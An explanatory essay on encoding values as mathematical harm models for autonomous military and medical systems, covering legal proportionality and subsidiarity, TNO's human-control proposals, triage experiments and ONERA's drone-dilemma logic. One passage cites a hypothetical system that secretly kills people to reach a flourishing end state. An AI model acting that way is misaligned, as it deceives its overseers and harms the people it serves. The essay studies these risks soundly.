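# Encoding ethical values as a mathematical harm model for an autonomous system

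## What a harm model is, and the two tests it must express

A harm model is an approximate statement of the values and goals that an automated system must respect, written in a form the system can compute with. Some researchers call it a moral model. It is most needed when a machine has to act faster than a person can decide, as when more missiles approach a ship at once than its crew has time to judge one by one. People therefore have to decide beforehand what the machine may do. They must specify at least which harms count, how much weight each carries, which gains can outweigh them, and which acts no gain can justify.

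The term "harm model" comes from Dutch defence research. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) describes it as an approximate representation of values and goals that may serve as an instruction to the system. Self-driving cars need such a model too. *Developing moral models for AI systems*, from TNO, the Dutch research organisation where all three work, gives the example of a driver who pulls over illegally to let an ambulance pass. Few people would object, but a car that obeys every traffic rule without exception would stay where it is.

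To handle the ambulance, the designers of an automated car need a list of attributes, the morally relevant features on which its possible actions differ. Here these might be the delay to the patient, the danger to anyone standing at the roadside and the breach of the traffic rule. The designers give each attribute a weight, a number that fixes how much it counts against the others. A goal function then combines the weighted attributes into one score per action, and the car takes the action with the highest score. The simplest goal function is a weighted sum of expected harms and benefits:

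G(a) = w₁·E[x₁ | a] + w₂·E[x₂ | a] + … + wₙ·E[xₙ | a]

In this formula *a* is an action, xᵢ is the amount of attribute *i* that results from it, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight, negative for harms and positive for benefits. E[xᵢ | a] is the expected amount, which is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. An action with a 1 in 100 chance of injuring two people and an action with a 1 in 50 chance of injuring one person both have 0.02 expected injuries. A weighted sum therefore scores these two risks the same, even if people would not.

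The weights contain no information about traffic. The world model, which represents the system's surroundings and what its actions would cause, has to indicate whether somebody is standing on the verge and what would happen to them if the car pulled over.

Designers can also impose a hard constraint, a rule that no benefit can outweigh. The program discards every action that breaks the rule before it compares scores. TNO's example is capping the car's speed at the local limit, which designers can guarantee, but TNO concedes that this does not go far enough. If the whole traffic code is a hard constraint, the car will not break a rule to make way for the ambulance. It will make way if designers instead give a breach a finite weight, but then it will also break the rule for any other benefit that is large enough, including some the designers never considered.

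TNO hopes that a car with such a specification could calculate the morally just behaviour "in every imaginable situation". Elands and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that moral models and world models are by definition approximations of reality and that how well they work depends on the situation. Their view is easier to defend, since someone has to list the attributes in advance.

### Proportionality and subsidiarity in law

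Lawyers have long experience in judging harm done for a purpose, and two of their tests give a measure of what a harm model must be able to express. Proportionality is the test of whether the value of an action's aim justifies the harm expected from it. Subsidiarity is the test of whether a less harmful means would achieve the same aim. (The European Union uses the word for a principle about levels of government, which is a different matter.)

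Dutch criminal law applies both tests to self-defence. Under Section 41 of the Netherlands' *Criminal Code* (2012), a person is not liable for an offence that is necessary to defend themselves, another person or property against an immediate, unlawful attack. The section doesn't name either test, but the Dutch supreme court, the Hoge Raad (2023), finds both in the requirement of necessary defence. Subsidiarity concerns whether defence was necessary at all, and proportionality concerns whether the chosen manner of defence was called for. For example, a deep and potentially fatal stab wound is in principle out of proportion to an attack with bare hands.

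The case before the court shows that an act can pass one test and fail the other. A man had undertaken to protect another man and his family, and carried an illegal, loaded pistol for the purpose. Two attackers arrived, and one of them, holding a claw hammer, pinned the protected man against his own front door. The second attacker, who was unarmed, chased the guard across the street and gave up. The guard cocked the pistol and advanced on him, aiming, then slipped. When the attacker ran at him again, the guard shot him in the thigh and, seconds later, in the chest, and killed him. The appeal court found that the guard's act met the subsidiarity requirement, because withdrawing was not a realistic alternative in such a threatening situation. But it found the act disproportionate, because aimed shots at the body of an unarmed man bore no reasonable relation to his attack. The Hoge Raad let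 the judgment stand.

This reasoning is hard to turn into a formula for several reasons. The court's standard is whether the defence was *not unreasonably* out of proportion, which allows a range of responses, whereas a goal function returns a single best one. The appeal court also remarked that the guard could have fired into the air or threatened from a distance. These are less harmful means, so by the definitions above they fall under subsidiarity, but the court discussed them under proportionality. The Hoge Raad itself says the two requirements are connected and cannot always be sharply distinguished. The judges also left the hammer out of the balance, because the guard had not shot at the man who held it, and the victim's skill as a kickboxer, because the guard did not know of it. They demanded more of the guard than of an ordinary citizen, since he had come prepared and had military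 training. A sum over outcomes has no obvious place for an agent's knowledge, preparation or training.

Article 7 of the Dutch Police Act 2012 sets out the two tests for the police. According to an official answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, officers may use force if the aim justifies it, given the dangers involved, and if they cannot achieve that aim in another way. The force must also be reasonable and moderate in relation to the aim. The European Court of Human Rights words its standard differently. According to Schalkwijk's *The assessment of police violence in the Netherlands*, the Court requires potentially lethal force to be absolutely necessary and used only to avert an immediate threat to life or serious bodily harm, while lesser physical force must be strictly necessary because of the person's own conduct. Schalkwijk argues that whether the Dutch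 proportionality test includes that standard depends on how the assessor conducts the test.

People can agree that police force must be proportionate and subsidiary yet disagree about whether it was in a particular case. Schalkwijk works for an organisation that campaigns against police violence, but his opening case illustrates this problem whichever side one takes. At a demonstration in The Hague in 2021, officers struck a man with batons and kicked him, and a police dog bit him. The UN Special Rapporteur on Torture publicly condemned the footage. In 2024, a Dutch court acquitted two of the officers, holding that the force was proportionate and subsidiary and adding that criminal courts should be cautious in such assessments.

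Boddens Hosang and Gill (2019) explain in *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium* that a civilian has a duty to retreat when an escape route is open, but that Dutch practice does not apply this duty to soldiers on operations because it would impede the mission. Subsidiarity can therefore require different actions from a soldier and a civilian in the same situation, because the civilian's list of options includes leaving. Outside armed conflict, which has its own body of law, soldiers must still use the least harmful means as far as possible, usually by giving a warning and then escalating gradually. Lethal force requires a clear danger to life or of serious injury that lesser means cannot remove, and it is not normally permitted in defence of property. The rule on property resembles a hard constraint with an exception, since lethal force may be lawful where losing control of the property, such as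 certain weapons, would endanger life.

Boddens Hosang and Gill add that a force charged with keeping public order needs training and equipment so that it does not automatically resort to lethal means. The same applies to machines. A system with only one way of acting trivially passes the subsidiarity test whenever it has to act, so part of the test applies to the people who decide what to build into it.

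The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, addressed how far such judgments can be written down beforehand in its advice on police force in the Staatscourant (2021), the official gazette. The written instruction for officers provides a lower limit, and somebody still has to weigh proportionality and subsidiarity in the concrete case. Criteria that are too specific can keep an officer from responding adequately and in time. The Council considered this tension between clarity and room to judge inherent in the work. A harm model gives up most of that room because it needs a number or a procedure for the weighing that the law leaves to an officer on the spot.

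Courts split this weighing into finer steps when they review laws that restrict fundamental rights. Martin Borowski's *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* lists four: a legitimate end, suitability, necessity, and proportionality in the narrower sense. Necessity is close to what Dutch lawyers call subsidiarity. Germany once banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses to protect buyers who might mistake them for chocolate. Its Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a label would have protected buyers equally well and interfered less with rights.

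In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014), the legal theorist Robert Alexy explains the suitability step by Pareto-optimality, the idea that one should never pass up an improvement on one side that leaves the other no worse off. If a measure obstructs something of value without promoting its own aim, dropping it brings a gain and no loss. The same reasoning covers the chocolate case, because the label serves buyers just as well as the ban and burdens the makers less. Neither step requires anyone to say how much consumer protection is worth in units of commercial freedom, but proportionality in the narrower sense does.

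### The tests as operations

The distinction still holds when written as arithmetic. For each option *a*, let p(a) be the probability that it achieves the aim and h(a) its expected harm. Let V be the worth of the aim, measured as the amount of harm that people would accept for certain success.

- Subsidiarity: among the options that achieve the aim with sufficient probability, keep the one with the lowest h(a).
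- Proportionality: carry out that option only if p(a)·V exceeds h(a).

In an invented example, options A and B each achieve the aim with probability 0.9, but A has an expected harm of 4 and B has one of 1. Option C is to do nothing, which achieves nothing and causes no harm. The last two columns give the score p(a)·V − h(a) for a minor aim and for an important one.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected harm | Score if V = 1 | Score if V = 10 |
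|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 | −3.1 | 5 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subsidiarity rules out A whatever the value of V, because B always scores 3 points higher. The choice between B and C does depend on V. B is better only if 0.9·V exceeds 1, which means the aim must be worth more than about 1.1 units of harm. Measuring probabilities and injuries cannot determine V. Proportionality alone is not enough either, since A also has a positive score at V = 10. A sufficiently important aim would therefore justify A unless the model also tested for a less harmful means.

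A model that only minimises the harm it causes always selects C, however important the aim, because V does not appear in its formula. Where the aim is itself to prevent harm, designers might fix this by also counting the harm that failure would let happen. If that harm is 10 units, A's total is 5 (the 4 it causes, plus a 0.1 chance of 10), B's is 2 and C's is 10, so the model selects B. But the model still contains an exchange rate, because it assumes that a unit of harm the system fails to prevent counts exactly as much as a unit it inflicts, which many people would dispute.

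The example makes two simplifications that often don't hold in real cases. The first is that A and B succeed equally often. If B succeeded with probability 0.7, it would no longer be a substitute for A in the strict sense, and A would have the better weighted sum once V exceeded 15. Designers could avoid fixing V by setting a minimum probability of success, but the choice would then depend on that minimum, since 0.8 selects A and 0.7 selects B. The second simplification is that harm is a single number. If A mainly damages property and B carries a small risk of injury, someone has to weigh property against injury before calling either option less harmful. Designers can apply subsidiarity without weights only when one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one.

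### Where errors enter

When a system with a harm model does the wrong thing, the fault can lie in the values, in the facts or in the way the formula combines them. If V should be 10 and a designer enters 1, the values are wrong, and the system does nothing when it should have chosen B. Leaving an attribute off the list is also an error in the values. Wrong facts come from the world model. If B actually causes a harm of 6, its correct score is 3 and A is the better option, but a system that predicts a harm of 1 will still choose B. The formula can be wrong even when every input is right, as when it minimises harm and ignores the aim, or when it uses a weighted sum that lets gains elsewhere outweigh the violation of something people regard as a hard constraint.

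Each kind of error needs a different remedy. Better sensors and more data help correct factual errors. Values have to come from people with the standing to set them. Neither more data nor consultation will fix a formula that combines good inputs badly. A system's behaviour alone may not reveal which remedy it needs. In the example, the system does nothing if V is too low, if the world model puts the chance of success at 0.05 instead of 0.9, or if the formula omits the aim, and these three cases look the same to an observer.

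## The Dutch defence proposal: values fixed before the mission

In 2019, Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO proposed in *Militaire Spectator*, a Dutch military journal, who should set the values in an autonomous military system's harm model and how to give the system those values as a goal function before a mission starts. They wanted to address meaningful human control, the requirement that people determine what a machine does and answer for it. In their view, several people in different roles exercise this control, partly before anyone switches the machine on. Much of the debate is about whether a person is "in the loop" when a weapon acts, but the TNO researchers find such terms confusing because they suggest that control lies with one person in one control loop.

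### Two goal functions

The proposal divides the task between a legislature and a commander. The legislature writes an *ethical goal function*, which contains society's ethical values and the laws of war and should preferably hold for any type of military operation. The commander writes a *mission goal function* for a single operation, which must comply with the ethical function. He bases it on the strategic goals and the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) that he receives from the government and the military authorities. If no ethical function exists when a mission begins, a commander who is short of time may write the ethical part himself, and the legislature can evaluate his choices.

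During the mission, the system estimates the state of the world, predicts how each available action would change it and proposes the course of action with the best score. It explains the plan to the commander, who can approve or veto it. Nobody may let the system alter its own goal function. The manufacturer is responsible for testing the system against the goal functions, and the courts decide who is to blame for anything unlawful. Elands and colleagues contrast this with current operations, in which so many people and programs contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who was responsible. For example, armed forces already use software to estimate collateral damage, and its designers decided which information counts.

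The proposal leaves at least one value judgement unassigned. Actions rarely have certain results, so the system must combine a plan's possible results into one score. Elands and colleagues mention using the average or only the worst case, but do not say who should choose, so an engineer will decide if the legislature does not. If plan A is certain to injure one person and plan B has a 2% chance of injuring twenty, B is better on average, with 0.4 expected injuries against 1, but A is better in the worst case.

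Elands and colleagues grant that rules of engagement programmed into a machine are transparent, and that people can generally tell when the machine has broken one. But they consider it hardly feasible to write a rule for every situation, and rules can conflict. When an armed drone flies over a crowd, for example, an order to shoot down every armed drone conflicts with an order never to endanger civilians. They write that only a trade-off between the utilities of the actions can resolve such a conflict, which is too strong, because a strict ranking of the rules would also resolve it. However, if the civilian rule always comes first, the slightest risk to one civilian rules out any defence, so there is still a good case for weights.

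The proposal includes an option to hard-code some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as a "red line", which makes them hard constraints. The system may then miss higher-scoring solutions, but people will understand its behaviour faster and trust it more. *Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) summarises Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which governs internal armed conflicts, as prohibiting force against anyone who takes no part in the fighting. A finite weight can't express that prohibition, because a large enough military gain would outweigh it. This is a better reason for red lines than trust, and it means they should not be optional for rules of this kind.

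### Scoring the act as well as its outcome

The mission goal function assigns a value to every possible transition of the world, rather than specifying a desired end state. This idea comes from *augmented utilitarianism*, a framework by Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester, who also co-wrote the 2019 article. Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its outcome alone, using a utility function of the form U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world afterwards. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) warn that such a function can reward reaching a good state by terrible means. For example, a system with the goal of making all people flourish could secretly kill people until the few who remain all flourish.

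Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, propose a function with more terms:

Uₓ(s, a, s′)

Here, s is the state before the action, a is the action, s′ is the state after it and x is the person who judges. The function must include the action because, according to the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, people condemn an act more strongly the more they perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. A death in a landslide and a death from a gunshot may leave the same s′, but only the shooting involves an agent. The function includes the observer x because judgements of the same event vary with people's culture, past experience and even bodily state. Judgements also change over time, so Aliman and Kester want societies to renew their goal functions at regular intervals, as they hold votes.

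The extra terms can account for facts that a sum over outcomes misses, such as the preparation and military training of the armed guard in the Hoge Raad's case. These facts are part of s, the state before the shot, but someone still has to decide how much the guard's preparation should count against him.

The extra terms also multiply the work. A model with 100 states and 10 actions needs 100 values for U(s′) but up to 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 for U(s, a, s′), and it needs them from every observer. Aliman and Kester accept that rating transitions one by one would not scale, and propose an approximation:

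U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ · fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ is a cluster of related, measurable attributes. Each member of society, *n*, chooses a function *f* and a weight *w* for the cluster. The function might rise in a straight line or level off. Each person's weights sum to 1, so everyone distributes one vote over the attributes. People must agree on the list of attributes, the method of adding up and a way to check the result later, but their weights can differ. A group of experts may stand in for society, and legal rules can enter as constraints.

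This is again a weighted sum. The formula fixes the total of each person's weights but not the range of their functions, so the votes can be unequal. Someone whose functions run from 0 to 100 would have far more influence than someone whose functions run from 0 to 1, unless the designers put all the functions on a common scale.

Steen and colleagues, who also work at TNO, raise a deeper objection to sums of this kind, which is that some values, such as the safety of one's own troops and the goodwill of the local population, may have no common measure. They would rather support an operator's judgement than program ethics into the machine. Aliman and Kester could reply that an operator who chooses between the two values also trades one against the other, without stating a number. That is true, but the operator can change the rate from case to case, while a goal function fixes it for every future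 case.

Augmented utilitarianism also describes what people judge to be right without claiming that they are correct. If most voters cared little about foreign civilians, the function would give those civilians little weight unless a legal constraint prevented it. To check a function before use, Aliman and Kester suggest showing people simulated events, as films or in virtual reality, and recording how pleasant or unpleasant they feel from moment to moment. Their measure adds up these feelings over the whole simulation and all viewers. This total is a doubtful measure of moral acceptability, because lawful and necessary force can be unpleasant to watch, and a longer film of the same event would accumulate more unpleasantness.

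### The feedback loop

None of this says who should sit down with whom to write a goal function for a particular weapon. In their 2023 position paper, Elands and colleagues proposed a procedure for it, the *socio-technological feedback loop*. It consists of four nested loops that run at different speeds, and each sets limits for the ones inside it:

- In the governance loop, legislators, lawyers and ethicists arrive at laws, policies and guiding principles.
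- In the design loop, designers and developers decide how people and the machine will share control, and which limits users will be able to set.
- In the configuration loop, developers build the system to that design, and users set constraints or restrict its use.
- In the operation loop, users put the system to work, for instance by dividing tasks between people and the machine or by steering it remotely.

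Experience in operation can lead people to revisit any of the outer loops. If a system meets circumstances nobody foresaw, the remedy may be a new setting, a new design or a new law.

The work starts with a team that includes legislators, legal experts, ethicists, military users, engineers and non-governmental organisations, all with a mandate to make decisions. The team assesses what unintentional harm one system could cause in one context, then defines the mission goals and the values that apply. Elands and colleagues say that people must make these values explicit in relation to the mission goals to satisfy proportionality and subsidiarity, which is still unusual in military operations. Current practice specifies only constraints, such as rules of engagement, which do not state the value of achieving the mission goals.

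Next, the team decides whether to use a harm model and of what type. For a fairly predictable system in a bounded setting, such as the paper's example of Goalkeeper, a gun that defends Dutch naval ships at close range, a set of rules may be enough. For more complex situations that stay close to what the designers had in mind, the team needs methods that improve cooperation between people and the machine. When a situation is both complex and too fast for people, the team has to compare the danger that the machine acts on an incomplete statement of values with the danger that people come to harm because nobody deployed it. If the second danger is greater, the team may choose *human-before-the-loop* control, in which people fix values and limits beforehand. Elands and colleagues want a mathematical harm model for this case, with the values as explicit as possible.

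The team then tests the approach in many situations, for example by simulation, to see whether unintentional harm stays below an acceptable level. If it does, the system may enter service, subject to periodic checks.

This procedure specifies who decides more clearly than what they should write down. It contains no formula for either legal test, and the team must make its own judgement of proportionality when it sets the "acceptable level" of harm. The team's composition therefore matters a great deal, but Elands and colleagues acknowledge that no institution yet exists to assess whether a team adequately represents everyone with a stake.

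### The counter-drone scenario in numbers

The 2023 paper includes a scenario that shows what a harm model would have to weigh. UN soldiers hold a compound in a country at civil war. Villagers are fleeing towards it from insurgents, and dozens of small drones armed with grenades are also approaching. The commander can shoot the drones down, but grenades that explode above the villagers could kill them. She launches her own drone to watch the area, so that she can attack only the drones that can be shot down without putting villagers at risk, but then she loses the picture from it.

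She can keep firing without knowing where the refugees are, cease fire, or switch the counter-drone system to automatic. The system still receives information from her drone, and its designers built it not to attack drones flying above people. This red line does not remove the risk to the refugees, because the automatic mode is less accurate than a skilled operator.

Elands and colleagues give no numbers, so the expected serious injuries below, among the refugees and in the compound, are invented. The total harm is *w* times the number of injuries among the refugees plus the number in the compound, where *w* is the weight of a refugee's injury relative to an injury in the compound.

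| Option | Refugees | Compound | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 6 | Total if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire blind | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| Cease fire | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Automatic mode | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

Automatic mode is best when injuries to refugees and soldiers count equally, and it stays best until a refugee's injury counts six times as much as a soldier's. Above that weight, ceasing fire is better. Firing blind is best only if a refugee's injury counts less than a twelfth as much as a soldier's. In a vote like the one Aliman and Kester propose, with linear functions on a common scale, people would have to give refugees more than six sevenths of the weight, on average, for ceasing fire to rank first in the model.

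The threshold of six depends heavily on the world model's injury estimates, not only on values. If the model predicted 0.7 injuries among the refugees in automatic mode instead of 0.6, the threshold would fall to three, and ceasing fire would be preferred above it. If a legislature fixed *w* at 4, the system would therefore choose automatic mode under the estimate of 0.6 and cease fire under the estimate of 0.7.

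Then the first refugees reach the compound, where they can't immediately find shelter and the incoming drones endanger them too. Suppose this raises the harm to refugees under a cease-fire from 0.5 to 1.5. Automatic mode is now better than ceasing fire for both groups, whatever the weight, and firing blind is best only at weights below a twelfth, which are indefensible. The model can therefore apply subsidiarity without settling how much a refugee counts against a soldier. The commander in the scenario also chooses automatic mode and has her people help the refugees find shelter.

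However, this result relies on treating all injuries to refugees alike. Suppose that the 0.6 injuries in automatic mode all come from the UN force's own fire, and the 1.5 under a cease-fire all come from the insurgents. Distinguishing them takes a function of the form U(s, a, s′) rather than U(s′). If people judge an injury that the force inflicts three times as severely as one it fails to prevent, the 0.6 counts as 1.8. Ceasing fire is then the better option again once refugees count more than twice as much as people in the compound. U(s, a, s′) may be closer to how people judge, but it brings back the disagreement about weights that U(s′) had avoided.

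A harm model can also apply subsidiarity only to options that somebody has listed. One of the commander's best moves was launching a drone to locate the refugees, which let her defend the compound with less risk to them. Aliman and Kester (2022) note in *Moral programming* that, depending on the framework, a moral model assumes designers know all the options in advance, while people facing a moral decision may create new ones. They therefore treat moral models as fallible rules of thumb that need regular revision. Elands and colleagues want the human operator to take over when the model does not cover the situation.

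Publishing the ethical goal function could also help the insurgents in this scenario. If they learn that the system will not attack drones above people, they have a reason to route their drones over the refugees. In 2019, Elands and colleagues counted it as an advantage that a state could publish the function for the public, allies and courts to inspect. Aliman and Kester do consider attackers who search a utility function for weak points, and they propose building more knowledge of human moral judgement into it. That would not help here, because the insurgents would be exploiting a value that the designers got right.

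### Whether advance specification relieves commanders

Elands and colleagues argued in 2019 that deciding dilemmas in advance would take moral pressure off commanders, who might otherwise become over-cautious. Their proposal would relieve only some of that pressure, because the legislature sets the general values but the commander still writes the mission function and approves or vetoes the plan. In the scenario, the hardest decision is which mode to use, and the commander makes it under fire.

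Experiments at TNO provide some evidence, though from medicine rather than combat. They build on *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*, a 2020 paper that proposed standard patterns for dividing moral decisions between people and software agents. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) tested three of these patterns in a simulated pandemic with too few hospital beds. In the advice pattern, the agent recommends and the person decides. In the shared pattern, the agent handles routine patients and passes the morally difficult ones to the person, who can change how the patients are divided. In the autonomous pattern, the agent decides on every patient using values the person stated beforehand, and the person can only watch.

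The autonomous agent used a small harm model. A patient with severe symptoms scored 3, one with average symptoms 2 and one with mild symptoms 1. Participants said in a questionnaire whether age, profession, gender and family situation should give priority, and to whom. Each stated preference then raised or lowered a patient's score by 0.25. Patients needed a score of at least 2.5 for a bed in intensive care and at least 1.5 for a bed on the ward. A patient with average symptoms who was favoured by all four preferences would score 3 and go to intensive care. A severely ill patient disfavoured by all four would score 2 and go to the ward. The researchers did not ask how strong each preference was, so their choice of 0.25 determined when social factors could override medical need.

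All seven health professionals who took part found the autonomous pattern uncomfortable, and they stressed that they could not overrule the agent. They did not feel responsible for its decisions. Some had little motivation to supervise it, and one said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Three preferred the advice pattern, and two more would have combined it with the shared pattern.

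Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the test with 21 people from outside medicine. Participants reported a lower moral load when the agent decided alone than in any other condition, which supports the claim of relief. But decisions in this autonomous pattern complied less with the ethical guidelines, as judged by a triage expert, than those in the advice and shared patterns. Compliance did not differ significantly from that of participants working without an agent. More simulated patients also survived in the advice and shared patterns. Participants felt about equally in control in every condition, so a commander's sense of control may be poor evidence of actual control.

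One likely reason is that people considered future patients. Some participants gave a severely ill but fit patient a place on the ward, against the guidelines, to save an intensive-care bed for someone who might need it more. Departing from the guidelines for one patient helped them comply better across the group. The agents could not change goals in this way. This is a stronger objection to a simple scoring rule than to specifying values in advance, because a better model could take future patients into account.

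Participants' stated values did not predict their own triage decisions, which is more troubling for any plan to fix values beforehand. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their method of eliciting values was unsuitable, partly because abstract statements do not evoke the emotions of a real decision. If so, a legislature that sets weights in the abstract might face the same problem.

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports similar results on autonomy. Its 72 participants fought simulated fires with a more and a less autonomous agent, and moral trust, agreement with the agent and meaningful human control were all higher with the less autonomous one. None of these studies covers the case that human-before-the-loop control is meant for, in which a person has no time to decide. During a mass missile attack, for example, a commander cannot use the advice pattern,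 even if it works well in a hospital.

### The cost of overriding the machine

Under the 2019 proposal, the commander or an operator can abort a mission if the system malfunctions or performs well below expectations. But anyone who overrides a plan that the machine derived from the goal functions is accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and may have to justify the decision in court. This rule is sound because the legislature's values would have no force if commanders could set the ethical function aside whenever they disliked the result.

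Elands and colleagues describe a commander's duty to justify overriding a plan, but no equally explicit duty for one who lets a bad plan go ahead. Suppose that wrongly overriding a plan and wrongly accepting it would do equal harm. A commander should then override a plan once she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If she gives the burden of justifying an override 40% as much weight as that harm, she will override only when she is more than 70% sure the plan is wrong. She will therefore accept plans that she thinks are between 50% and 70% likely to be wrong. Requiring the same justification for approving a doubtful plan would remove this bias, but it would also restore some of the pressure that the proposal was meant to relieve.

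People may defer to a machine even without a penalty for overriding it. In the study by van der Waa and colleagues, many of the professionals took a difference between the agent's advice and their own opinion as a sign to change their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", since the agent had learned from other people's choices. People could defer even more to a goal function that carries the authority of parliament. These experiments did not penalise overriding the agent, so they do not measure how strongly a penalty would deter people from doing so.

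### The state of validation

Elands and colleagues at TNO wrote in 2019 that the advantages of their framework "remain to be validated through scientific research". As a first step, they announced choice experiments, a method later used to derive weights for a Dutch goal function for automated vehicles. In 2023, Elands and colleagues still described the feedback loop as "heavily under research" and expected complex systems in complex situations to need substantial further work. Their scenario illustrates how the method could work in future and does not report a trial.

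TNO continues this work in its research programme Moral Models for AI Safety, which aims to develop broadly accepted methods for any domain, including healthcare, mobility and defence. TNO divides the task into finding out what people value, translating those values into specific behaviour, implementing them in the system, and continually evaluating and adapting the system's behaviour. In its programme description, online in 2026, TNO presents the development of moral models as an ongoing process and reports no test results. The triage study that TNO researchers published in January 2025 used an experiment from February 2021, and its agents scored hospital patients, not military targets.

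## Proportionality as a formula: a drone dilemma in logic and the weight formula in law

The TNO procedure includes a step where a team judges proportionality, but no formula for doing it. Researchers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, wrote a formula in formal logic and tried it on an invented dilemma about a drone. Robert Alexy wrote one in arithmetic to describe how constitutional courts weigh rights against each other. Both formulas need value judgements as inputs, and it is fairly easy to see which ones.

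### The drone dilemma

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) imagine a military drone on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone gets there, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm people.

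To make this computable, the ONERA researchers define four concepts:

- A *state* is a list of facts, each with two opposite values, such as "humans safe" and "humans harmed".
- A *decision* is a choice to do something, or to do nothing and let the world evolve.
- An *event* is something that happens and may change the facts. The function Event(d) gives the event that follows from decision *d*.
- An *effect* is the state after the event. The function Consequence(e, i) computes it from the event *e* and the initial state *i*.

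Keeping decisions apart from events allows the model to treat standing by as a choice, even when somebody else's missile does the damage. The dilemma has four facts:

| Fact | At the start | Drone interposes itself | Drone pursues its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | safe | safe | harmed |
| Drone | undamaged | destroyed | undamaged |
| Goal (destroying the launcher) | not reached | not reached | reached |
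| Factory | undamaged | threatened | undamaged |

The model assumes the drone has complete information about its options and their effects, and that every human life has equal value. It classifies each decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined under three ethical frameworks.

Under the utilitarian framework, a decision is acceptable only if both its good facts and its bad facts are preferable to those of the alternative. Without a ranking of people against factories, both decisions are undetermined. Bonnemains and colleagues therefore rank any fact about humans above any fact about goods, which makes interposing acceptable and pursuing the goal unacceptable. They concede that this ranking ignores magnitude, so a slight injury would outweigh the loss of any number of factories.

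The duty-based framework classifies a decision as good, neutral or bad in itself, regardless of its consequences. The researchers assume that both decisions are good in this context, so both are acceptable and the framework doesn't help the drone choose.

The third framework is the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. In the ONERA version, a decision is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

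- The decision itself is good or neutral.
- No bad fact is an end, or a means to a good fact.
- The bad facts are proportional to the good ones.

The condition on means explains why two well-known trolley cases are judged differently. *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, applies an earlier version of the model to both. Diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one is acceptable because that person's death does nothing to save the five, whereas pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body is unacceptable because his death is a means of saving them.

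The same condition rules out interposing the drone, since the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Pursuing the goal meets the condition, because the harm to the civilians does not help to destroy the launcher. Whether pursuing the goal is proportional depends on how one compares sets of facts.

| Framework | Interpose | Pursue the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, without a ranking | undetermined | undetermined |
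| Utilitarian, humans above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Duty-based | acceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect | unacceptable | acceptable or unacceptable |

Few people would think it wrong to sacrifice a drone to save lives, and Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether we shouldn't expect it of a machine. Designers could reverse the verdict against interposing the drone by deleting its destruction from the list of bad facts, since interposing would then meet all three conditions. The logic would stay the same, and the verdict would change because someone had decided what counts as a harm.

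### The ordering that the logic does not supply

In this model, a bad fact is proportional to a good one if it is less important than the good fact or close to it in importance. The researchers assume that losing the drone, missing the goal and leaving the factory under threat are each proportional to keeping people safe, and that harm to people is proportional to keeping the factory undamaged.

Without this last assumption, pursuing the goal could not be proportional. The assumption also fits badly with the ranking of humans above goods that the same researchers use for the utilitarian verdict. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because "close to" allows the harm to be somewhat more important than the benefit, but a designer could drop either one and the logic would still run. Bonnemains and colleagues write that importance "depends on the context and on the agent", and acknowledge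 that they have not described how to obtain the orderings.

Even a complete ordering of single facts does not determine how to compare several harms with several benefits. The 2018 model offers two criteria. Under *each for one*, every bad fact must be proportional to at least one good fact. Under *one for each*, every good fact must have at least one bad fact that is proportional to it. Pursuing the goal passes *each for one*, because the harm to people is proportional to the factory's safety. It fails *one for each*, because that harm is not proportional to saving the drone. Oddly, the same harm would pass if the factory's safety were the only benefit, so the added benefit of saving the drone counts against the decision.

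Adding a harm can also make a decision pass *one for each*. In the 2016 version of the work, Sam wants some candy, and guilt is a harm proportional to it. If he kills the seller, he goes to jail and never has candy again, and neither harm is proportional to the candy. The killing therefore fails both criteria. If Sam would also feel guilty, the candy has one bad fact that is proportional to it, and the killing passes *one for each*. The condition that the decision itself be good or neutral would presumably still exclude the killing, but a proportionality test should not give a better result because a harm was added. *Each for one* avoids this error but never adds harms up, so if each of fifty injuries is proportional to the aim, all fifty together also pass.

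The facts in the model also have no amounts or probabilities, so "humans harmed" covers both one light wound and a hundred deaths. None of the double-effect conditions requires comparing a decision with its alternatives, so if the drone had two ways of destroying the launcher and one injured more people, both might be acceptable. This version of the doctrine therefore expresses proportionality but not subsidiarity.

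It can also leave a machine with no permitted option. Under *one for each*, both of the drone's decisions are unacceptable. In the bridge case, pushing the man and doing nothing are both unacceptable too.

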